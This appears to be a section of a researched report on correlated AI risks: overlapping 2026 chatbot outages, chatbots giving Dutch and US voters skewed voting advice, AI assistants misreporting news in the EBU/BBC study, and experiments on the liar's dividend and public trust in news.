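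| OpenAI services, 23 July 2026 | About 3 hours 40 minutes | About 6 hours 40 minutes | OpenAI had to wait for its provider, whose defences then caused more errors |
| OpenAI services, 25 July 2026 | 51 minutes, then again after it returned | About 3 hours, with a working spell in between | An automatic system put the fault back |

These were failures of servers and networks, not of a model's judgement. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) describes another, in which mismatched server settings caused about two hours of errors in January. An outage is in one respect easier to deal with than a wrong answer, because customers know at once to use something else.

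Switching to another AI system when one fails doesn't always work. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok had overlapping outages, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Anthropic's programming interface and coding tools failed, among other services, and Grok was down for three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. A company that used one of these systems as a backup for another could have lost both.

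If each service were down for 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down together for about half a minute a year. That makes a shared cause look likely, but the calculation is crude. Services may fail more often during working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes, and people overlook the many mornings when outages don't coincide.

OpenAI blamed its outage on a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre that also affected other companies using it. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause.

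### Has an AI failure disabled an essential service?

As of early December 2026, no correlated AI failure appears to have disabled an essential service. The Berkeley Profile's harm factor concerns robustness failures across several high-stakes fields, such as critical infrastructure. CrowdStrike's update fits that description because it disrupted aviation, health care and emergency calls on the same day. The Waymo stall delayed emergency crews in one city, but those services kept working. The GPT-4o update affected far more people but did not stop any service.

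The lack of reported cases is fairly good evidence that AI has not caused sudden breakdowns, because a hospital network or power grid that stopped working because of AI would make headlines. It is much weaker evidence against errors that leave a service running, such as bad decisions by a flawed lending model.

A run of American outages in November 2026 did reach essential services, and AI seems to have played an indirect part in some of them. On 13 November a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft's email, payments at JPMorgan Chase and a classified network at the National Security Agency also failed that month. The government said it had no indication that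 the outages were linked, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, also concluded that the outages were probably unconnected.

AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA and banking outages. AI models now find security flaws so quickly that staff struggle to test each patch before installing it. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner attributed the outages to badly installed patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave a similar explanation for the NSA's outage. JPMorgan, however, blamed a software bug and did not mention AI.

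If Warner's office is right, the AI models worked as intended, and the failures came from people having to change too many systems too fast. Bank of America alone had hired 1,000 contractors for this work, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff. The failures could still be correlated, because one wave of discoveries put many organisations under the same pressure at once. But a faulty model would not be the shared cause, and a better model might have made the rush worse by finding more flaws. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he hopes the wave will peak and then subside as organisations fix the underlying problems in their software.

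## Chatbots that give many voters the same skewed advice

Bad advice doesn't interrupt a service, so it can go unnoticed until someone tests for it. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), ran such a test before the general election of 29 October 2025. It found that four companies' chatbots recommended one of the same two parties to more than half of a varied set of imaginary voters. By the US midterm elections of November 2026, some chatbots were declining to recommend candidates, but users could often get around the refusal. Experiments show that chatbots can change political views, but they don't show that skewed advice has ever decided an election.

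### Two parties for most voters

The AP tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. It gave the chatbots profiles of typical voters for each party, asked for voting advice and compared the results with those of two established Dutch online voting guides, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Users of these guides answer about 30 questions and see which parties' positions are closest to their own. Sources differ on the number of profiles. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports 200 for each party in parliament, while Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports 1,500.

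According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots' first choice was the PVV, Geert Wilders' far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and Labour, in more than 56 per cent of cases. For one chatbot the figure was over 80 per cent. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares as 30 per cent for the PVV and 25 per cent for GroenLinks-PvdA. The chatbots almost never suggested the farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democrats (CDA), the orthodox Protestant SGP or DENK, even when a profile exactly matched one of these parties' views.

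Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election. If each had the same number of profiles and the chatbots had matched every profile to its own party, the two favoured parties would have come first for 13 per cent of profiles (2 in 15). To reach 56 per cent, the chatbots must have sent at least 49 per cent of the other parties' profiles to one of those two.

Some of these mismatches would matter little to a voter, such as a socialist sent to GroenLinks-PvdA, because neighbouring parties agree on many issues. They mattered more for CDA supporters, because the AP found that the chatbots underrepresented the whole political centre.

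### Why this is correlated bias

The chatbot with the figure above 80 per cent explains only part of the result. If all four received the same profiles, the other three must have averaged just under half, more than three times the 13 per cent expected from accurate matching. One of those three could still have had little skew. But a CDA supporter who distrusted one chatbot's answer and asked another would often have received the same poor advice.

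Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project at the AP, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model may recommend a party that seems a safe choice for one end of the political spectrum, and may fail to distinguish parties with similar views. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were leading the polls at the time, so there was probably plenty of text about them. The amount of text can't be the full explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, though it is a young right-wing party with less media coverage.

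Investigators of disinformation can look for the person who spreads falsehoods on purpose, the accounts that repeat them and the false claim itself. The skew in the Dutch test needed no such person, and a chatbot could produce it without saying anything untrue about any party, because the damage came from the parties it left out.

Pieter Heerma, the Dutch interior minister, told parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker* (2026) that people can use disinformation to influence language models. Campaigns can also influence the models without lying. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that US campaign strategists have begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. Candidates who are vocal in the local press and on social media probably benefit already, because their views are easier for a chatbot to find.

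The way people ask for advice also affects which party a chatbot recommends. Before the same Dutch election, 47 employees of the radio station BNR asked four chatbots, without describing their own views, which single party to vote for if they wanted the country to do well. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* reports that ChatGPT mostly named D66, a progressive liberal party, Grok usually named the centre-right VVD, and Copilot declined. So the chatbots in the AP's test may not have had a fixed preference for two parties. Their shared skew appeared when they had to match a set of views to a party.

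### Opposite recommendations in the US midterms

A test before the US midterms found that two models had strong slants in opposite directions. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races. It demanded one name, gave no information about the voter and let the models search the web. It asked about each race three times through the models' APIs. The table uses the counts from 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？*.

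| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

When the chatbots named a Democratic or Republican candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97 per cent of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92 per cent. Local opinion made a limited difference. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

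Each model therefore gave nearly uniform advice across the country, but the two agreed in fewer than 10 per cent of races. Someone who consulted both would have discovered the disagreement. In the Dutch test, chatbots from different companies tended to share a skew, so comparing them would not have given a voter that warning.

Grok's slant may come partly from its search results, which included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Convovo changed two things at once, so this doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

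A model's political slant can also vary between versions and between tests. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes research on models released by late summer 2025 in which Grok's answers to contentious questions were the most left-wing. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in almost all the models. Those answers are not voting advice, so they can't show that Grok's slant has changed, but they are a reason not to predict a model's recommendations from its reputation.

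### More refusals, but errors remain

The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer Convovo's question. OpenAI argued that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, because it used the developer interface and explicitly demanded a recommendation. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Parikh later used simple prompts to get the consumer apps to recommend candidates, and that their choices largely matched the earlier results.

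Some models refuse political questions far more often than others. In *LLMs as voting advice machines*, a test in which imaginary US voters described their politics, Grok 4.1 Fast refused to advise 6.7 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 91.7 per cent. Newer versions tended to refuse more often than older ones. When Brookings gave chatbots two political quizzes, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer, while most others had safeguards that were easy to get around.

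A refusal in the developer's own app may also have no effect on products that other companies build on the model. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, small AI voting guides appeared for individual towns, including keus.nl, which used Anthropic's Claude. News reports described guides that gave incorrect information and recommended parties that were not standing, and the creator of keus.nl took it offline. The AP warned that month that chatbots were ignoring local parties, according to NL Times. *Researchers* (2026), from the University of Copenhagen, found that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini favoured certain Danish parties when asked whom to vote for.

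Chatbots also made errors on practical questions, such as when and how to vote. In October 2026 the Dewey Square Group tested seven AI products for a non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the US broadcaster NPR, says that 13.9 per cent of the answers were wrong or out of date. In 5.9 per cent, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. NPR also asked five chatbots for lists of candidates to vote for, and four supplied them when pushed. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of these findings.

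The seven products did not all make the same mistakes. Claude got about one in three voting questions wrong, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If Claude and ChatGPT answered the same questions, ChatGPT must have been right on at least 70 per cent of those Claude got wrong. Asking a second chatbot would therefore often have exposed the mistake, provided the voter knew which answer to believe.

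Voter guides may be more vulnerable to shared errors, because chatbots can draw on the same bad websites. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to give the congressional district 48 per cent of the time. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude presented local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-written, which suggests that errors can spread from one AI system to another.

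These tests used different questions and covered different elections, so they can't show whether chatbots have become less skewed since the Dutch test. They do suggest that developers have made direct recommendations harder to get in some apps without correcting the skew in the advice.

### How far a chatbot can move political views

Two large sets of experiments on political persuasion appeared in December 2025. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the measured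 effect of video advertisements in earlier presidential campaigns. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. They found that extra training for persuasion increased a model's persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and changes to its instructions by up to 27 per cent. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

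The chatbots in these experiments were told to persuade, while those in the Dutch test were asked to help. A one-line recommendation may influence voters less than a conversation full of arguments. But people who ask for advice may be more open to it than committed voters are to arguments from the other side.

In an experiment closer to ordinary advice, researchers tested an AI voter guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 US election. They built the guide on information from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election website. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that the guide's users chose candidates closer to their own policy views than people who used their preferred source of information did. This is evidence that good advice from AI can improve people's choices. It also makes it plausible that skewed advice could worsen them,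 especially since users rated this guide as trustworthy and unbiased and might trust a less accurate guide too.

### From one conversation to an election result

Suppose ten million people vote and a tenth of them consult a chatbot. If 4 per cent of those one million people shift their votes to party A, the party gains 40,000 votes, or 0.4 per cent of the total. If all 40,000 would otherwise have voted for its main rival, the margin between them moves by 80,000 votes in party A's favour.

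The result depends on the number of users, how long the effect lasts and whether the chatbots push in the same direction. Each row below changes one assumption in the example.

| Assumption changed | Votes moved to A | Votes moved away from A | Net gain for A | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 0.4% |
| 8% of voters consult a chatbot | 32,000 | 0 | 32,000 | 0.32% |
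| 40% of voters consult a chatbot | 160,000 | 0 | 160,000 | 1.6% |
| Two fifths of the shift lasts until the vote | 16,000 | 0 | 16,000 | 0.16% |
| Of those who shift, 60% move to A and 40% away | 24,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 0.08% |

The 4 per cent is an assumption. A shift of 3.9 points on a candidate-preference scale doesn't mean that 3.9 per cent of people change their vote, because someone can like a candidate more than before and still vote for the other one.

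Opposite slants, like those of GPT and Grok, would cancel fully only if they moved equal numbers of voters. If one product had ten times as many users as the other, most of its effect would remain. Even if the slants cancelled and the overall result didn't change, people who received poor advice may still have voted for someone who doesn't represent their views.

A net shift of 0.4 per cent, or 40,000 out of ten million votes, would not matter in most elections. In a 150-seat parliament elected by proportional representation, each seat takes about 67,000 of those ten million votes, so the shift is worth a little over half a seat. But D66 beat the PVV in the Dutch election by only about 30,000 votes, and the largest party usually takes the lead in forming a government.

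### Do enough voters rely on chatbots?

Surveys differ widely on how many Americans use AI for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 per cent of 5,273 US adults surveyed in October 2026 said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. In a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15 per cent planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). Schaul and Duncan cite a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. The questions cover different periods and kinds of use. Many people also read AI summaries above their search results without choosing to use a chatbot.

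A Dutch survey asked specifically about using AI for advice on whom to vote for, as distinct from looking up information. University of Amsterdam (2025) reports that 17.2 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 were likely to use AI for such advice, compared with 5.9 per cent of those aged 55 and over. A shared skew would therefore affect young voters most, and its overall effect could grow if they continue to use AI this way as they get older.

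Voters also hear from friends, parties and journalists, and these influences can be much stronger. In the Dutch election, the PVV fell from 37 seats to 26 and GroenLinks-PvdA from 25 to 20. The CDA, which the chatbots almost never suggested, rose from 5 to 18. Chatbots did not dominate the result, though nobody knows what would have happened without them.

Other sources of information protect voters less from skewed advice in races that get little coverage or have too many candidates to research. Robert Siebelink, a California voter who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer, felt overwhelmed by 61 candidates for governor and by the lower-profile races on the same ballot. He uploaded the ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. A voter in that position may have no earlier opinion to weigh against a bad suggestion.

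### How chatbots differ from newspapers and search engines

Voters already get skewed information from newspapers, which have always favoured some parties, and from search engines, which determine the pages people see first. Chatbot advice is harder to challenge than a newspaper's published endorsement, which rival papers and candidates can answer. The chatbot advises each user in private, so a party it leaves out has no chance to object. The user may also mistake the answer for a neutral calculation, particularly if they first gave the chatbot a list of their views.

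Voting guides can be biased too, but StemWijzer and Kieskompas show how they reach their results. Van der Burgt said that neither the AP nor journalists could determine exactly why a chatbot gives a particular answer. Outsiders can still look for patterns by asking the same questions many times. Convovo published every answer it collected. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, a public site that checks consumer AI products daily, has gathered 274,931 responses about US races.

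Such tests can reveal a general slant, but not what a chatbot told a particular voter after a long conversation or how many voters followed its advice. When a member of the Dutch parliament asked how many people had used the faulty municipal voting guides, Heerma had no figures. He also said that no Dutch authority had the power to act against unreliable or opaque AI voting guides.

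## AI errors in news and the loss of public trust

Voters who get skewed advice from a chatbot may never find out. When people do learn that AI makes mistakes or produces convincing fakes, they may stop believing accurate reports as well. AI assistants have often misreported the news, and experiments show that politicians can benefit from calling genuine evidence fake. There is much less evidence that AI has lowered public trust in news overall.

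### How separate errors become a shared loss

The Berkeley Profile lists damage to societal trust alongside two kinds of correlated failure, but the errors that damage trust don't have to be correlated. Suppose ten websites cover a town's news, and one begins to publish AI-written stories with invented details. Readers who know which site it is can avoid it, but those who know only that some local news is invented may trust all ten sites less, including the nine that are accurate.

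This kind of suspicion protects people poorly when most news is true. Suppose someone sees 950 genuine stories and 50 fakes and can't tell them apart. If they disbelieve 10 per cent of stories at random, they reject 95 genuine stories and 5 fakes. If a scandal about fakes makes them disbelieve 20 per cent, they reject 5 more fakes but also 95 more genuine stories. This is worthwhile only if believing a fake does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a genuine story, which could be true of a false medical warning but probably isn't true of most news.

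### Trust in AI, trust in news and deserved trust

Trust in AI and trust in news are separate attitudes. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, reports that 37 per cent of people surveyed trust most news most of the time, while 20 per cent trust news from AI chatbots. Among chatbot users, 44 per cent trust the news that chatbots provide, compared with 17 per cent of non-users.

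None of these figures shows whether the trust is deserved. Someone who stops relying on a chatbot that often gets the news wrong, or on a newspaper that prints false stories, is better off, so this loss of trust is not a harm. Harm occurs when people stop believing a source that is usually right, or when they keep believing one that isn't. A survey that records only the level of trust can't show whether the public has become more careful or too cynical.

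### 2,709 answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of how well AI assistants report the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real audiences and ranged from who the Pope was to how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. The broadcasters collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, and their journalists rated 2,709 of them.

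The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, and included missing sources and links that did not support the claim. Accuracy problems affected 20 per cent, and missing context affected 14 per cent. The journalists also checked whether the assistants confused opinion with fact or added opinions that the source had not expressed.

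| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's poor sourcing raised the overall figure considerably. About 34 per cent of the other three assistants' answers had a significant problem. The four assistants differed little on accuracy, with significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 per cent of each one's answers.

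ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still Pope weeks after he had died and Leo XIV had been elected. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. Outdated information was among the most common problems, and it could affect several assistants at once because old articles far outnumber new ones just after an event.

Errors also clustered on certain questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 per cent of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, as did 47 per cent of those on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9 per cent of those on the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. If all four assistants had these same rates and failed independently on each question, all four would fail together about 5 per cent of the time on the trade war, but less than once in 10,000 times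 on the World Cup. Comparing assistants therefore helps least with complicated or fast-moving stories, where readers are also least likely to already know the answer.

Assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions from individual broadcasters. Their errors could look like careful reporting. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant problems with those quotations. Perplexity, asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, attributed words to the city council that the BBC could not find anywhere. When wrong answers sound as confident as right ones, readers have little to judge them by except their general opinion of AI or of the outlet it cites.

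An accurate answer with a bad link could count as a significant problem, so the 45 per cent figure doesn't mean that nearly half the answers were false. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few people phrase questions that way, and the request may have caused some of the sourcing failures. The journalists were well placed to notice when an assistant misrepresented their own coverage, but their employers had an interest in the result. The EBU wants publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work.

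The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its results give some idea of progress. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent of 362 answers to 37 per cent of 237, a drop that chance would not easily explain. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, which could plausibly be chance with samples of this size. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the first test used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free versions.

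All these results come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they don't show error rates in late 2026. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary of the project by the German broadcaster DW, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### Who gets the blame

When an AI assistant misreports a story, the outlet it cites may lose trust as well. The EBU describes BBC audience research in which 42 per cent of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. People held both the AI company and the news organisation responsible.

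When Radio France journalists asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the assistant presented a crude joke from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as serious reporting. It also changed the joke's wording and linked to a video from a different news organisation. A reader could easily have concluded that Radio France had low standards.

A single fault of this kind can reduce trust in every outlet an assistant cites. If the assistant regularly mistakes satire for news, broadcasters in many countries may appear to have published nonsense, and none of them can fix it. But the 42 per cent figure comes from asking people what they would do, and their actual reactions may be milder. People must also notice an error before it can reduce their trust, so a reader who believes the satire is misinformed but has no reason to trust anyone less.

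Many people in Britain seem unlikely to look for errors. In the BBC research, just over a third of adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of those under 35. But in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 6 per cent of people in the UK trusted chatbots' answers about news. The BBC's question covered summaries of any kind, and some people may trust AI to summarise a document but not to report the news, so a single figure for "trust in AI" can mislead.

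Assistants can also influence trust by judging news sources. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a source is. If several models underrated the reliability of the same newspaper, they could discourage many readers from trusting it, even if they never misquoted it. For now the effect would probably be limited, because only 1 per cent of people say AI is their main source of news.

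### Calling a true report fake

Public doubt can also help people who have something to hide. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory comments about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron later called the benefit of such a claim the "liar's dividend". The claim can work without the liar producing a fake, as long as the public knows that convincing fakes exist.

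Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the tactic of falsely calling a true story misinformation in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, written by the researchers, that called the story misinformation. One version of the statement emphasised how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

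Both versions worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, respectively. A rise of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even supporters of the opposing party became more favourable towards the politician.

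Three of the four comparisons involving video showed no clear benefit. The exception was in November 2022, just after the US midterm elections, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Partisan feeling may have been stronger than usual, but people had also become more aware of deepfakes, realistic AI-made recordings of things that never happened. The share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22 to 8 per cent since the first experiment.

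A small experiment in Germany in early 2024 found a clearer result for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two US politicians slurring their words. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or claimed that the video was a deepfake. They rated politicians who claimed this about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale of leadership ability than those who apologised. Participants who read the false claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

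| Evidence of the scandal | False claim compared with | Participants | Effect on opinion of the politician | Effect on trust in the media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Silence | US adults | Up by 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations | No clear change |
| Video | Silence | US adults | No clear change, except for a rise of 0.14 in one comparison | No clear change |
| Text | An apology | US adults | Up by 0.10 standard deviations | Down by 0.12 standard deviations |
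| Video | An apology | Mostly students in Germany | Up by about 1.2 points out of 7 | No clear change |

The German result doesn't prove that video no longer persuades people. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The apology itself may explain much of the rest, since a politician who apologises for being drunk at work admits to it, which may lower people's opinion of them. The experiment couldn't test this because it had no group that saw the video without a response.

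It is also unclear how much the liar's dividend depends on public awareness of fakes. Schiff and colleagues compared calling a true story misinformation with a plain denial that mentioned no fakes. Calling it misinformation worked slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, but the difference could have been due to chance. Politicians denied true stories long before generative AI, and these experiments don't establish that they gain more from doing so now.

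The effect on trust in the media is weaker still. In the American experiments, a false claim of misinformation did not clearly lower trust compared with silence. It did lower trust compared with an apology, but so did a plain denial, and apologies may have raised trust by confirming that the reports were true. Between 23 and 33 per cent of participants who saw no false claim trusted the media. Each participant saw only one or two scandals, so the experiments can't show what happens when many politicians make such claims for years.

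Outside the laboratory, a false claim can do severe harm without changing average trust. In Gabon, according to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped prompt a failed military coup. In a tense situation, such a claim may do harm even if only a few armed people believe it or find it a useful excuse.

### Doubts about genuine news and video

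Warnings about AI can make people more suspicious without making them better at recognising fakes. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 897 Canadian adults. Some watched a video on how to make political disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Others watched one on using the same tools for art, and a control group watched neither. All then judged whether the events in eight news items, some genuine and some AI-generated, had really happened.

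People who had watched the disinformation video had 16 per cent higher odds of calling an item fake than the control group, which would raise the share of items called fake from, say, 52 to 56 per cent. The researchers found no sign that the effect was limited to items that were in fact fake. The art video had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

To measure how well people told the two kinds of item apart, the researchers used an index from signal detection theory, which separates skill from a general tendency to answer one way:

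d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of fake items that someone correctly calls fake, F is the share of genuine items they wrongly call fake, and z converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who calls 57 per cent of the fake items and 51 per cent of the genuine ones fake has a d′ of about 0.15. That was the average in the experiment, barely above zero, which is the d′ of someone who can't tell fake from genuine. The warning did not detectably improve d′.

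The evidence for extra suspicion is fairly weak. When Tulin and colleagues calculated each person's overall tendency to answer "fake", the three groups did not clearly differ. The analysis that found an effect seems to have treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which usually makes a result look more certain than it is.

Seeing AI-made videos may lead people to doubt videos made by people, even when the AI videos are clearly labelled. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 people in *Seeing Is Not Believing*. One group watched labelled AI videos and the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. The group that had seen AI videos first doubted the authenticity of the later videos more and had less confidence in their own judgement.

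*Deepfakes*, a student dissertation at the London School of Economics, reports a partial counterexample from an experiment with 163 people. Participants sorted 16 videos into real and fake, and tended to judge them real even though half were fake. Warning labels on some of the fakes did not make people more suspicious of the others, but they also did not improve accuracy.

A label can also fail to undo the damage from a fake. According to *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), deepfakes influenced even people who believed the warning and knew the video was fake. A label may therefore leave some of this influence in place while also adding to doubts about genuine videos. The studies measured these effects separately, though, so they may not occur together or add up.

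### Has trust in news fallen since chatbots spread?

Trust in news fell in 2026 after three years without change, according to Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which covers about 97,500 people in 48 markets, mostly countries. The share who trust most news most of the time dropped from 40 to 37 per cent, the lowest since the institute began asking in 2015. Trust fell significantly in 29 markets, and by at least five percentage points in 19 of them.

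Public trust stayed level for most of the period when ChatGPT grew from its launch in late 2022 to hundreds of millions of users, so the timing is little evidence that chatbots caused trust to fall. Their effect could have been delayed, but if the delay was long enough to fit the data, many other causes would fit too.

The countries with falling trust also don't match those where more people get news from chatbots. Worldwide, the share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year. In the United States the share didn't rise, but trust in news fell by five percentage points to 25 per cent. AI could still be to blame, because Americans could have lost trust after seeing AI-made pictures on social media or hearing warnings about deepfakes. The survey question on chatbots wouldn't measure either.

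The Reuters Institute puts more weight on political causes. Trust in news fell most in countries with unstable politics, divisive elections and a noisier supply of information, and politicians in many places attack journalists. Trust in parliaments was declining after the 2008 financial crisis, long before chatbots. In the five countries where trust in news fell most, trust in individual news outlets fell much less.

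A change in where people get their news may also have lowered average trust in the news. Over five years, the share of people who name social media and video sites as their main source rose from 22 to 30 per cent. Suppose 45 per cent of people who rely on traditional outlets trust the news, compared with 22 per cent of those who rely on social media. The shift would then lower the overall figure from 39.9 to 38.1 per cent, even if nobody's opinion of any source changed. A drop of less than two points over five years can't easily explain a fall of three points in one year.

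AI has a clearer link to people's worries than to their trust. The share of people concerned about telling real from fake online rose by four points to 62 per cent, with rises at least as large in every western European country in the survey. The institute connects the rise in western Europe with deepfakes and low-quality AI content, and also with political misinformation and social media more generally. But people can worry about fakes they have only heard about.

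A trend can't establish that AI caused the fall in trust, because there is no record of what trust would have been without AI. Comparing people who use chatbots for news with other people doesn't solve the problem, because the groups differ in other ways. The institute classes 38 per cent of these chatbot users as "news lovers", compared with 22 per cent of everyone surveyed. Some may also have turned to chatbots because they already distrusted the news. Researchers could learn more by following the same people for several years and recording the AI content they see.

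### Are fears of a collapse exaggerated?

Some researchers think the danger has been overstated. Tulin and colleagues report that Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that generative AI was unlikely to increase the quantity, quality or personalisation of disinformation. Other work has found that people encounter false information online less often than they assume. If most of what people see is true and they ignore most of the rest, fakes that are easier to make may not change much.

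*Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes experiments in which fake videos deceived people no more than other forms of fake news did. This is only partly reassuring, because people are not good at recognising any kind of fake. When researchers asked participants to sort real news clips from fake ones, even those who knew the most about politics got only about 60 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

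The prediction about quantity has also held up poorly in at least some cases. Tulin and colleagues cite later research showing that generative AI increased the scale of certain propaganda efforts. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because more propaganda doesn't necessarily mean that more people believe it.

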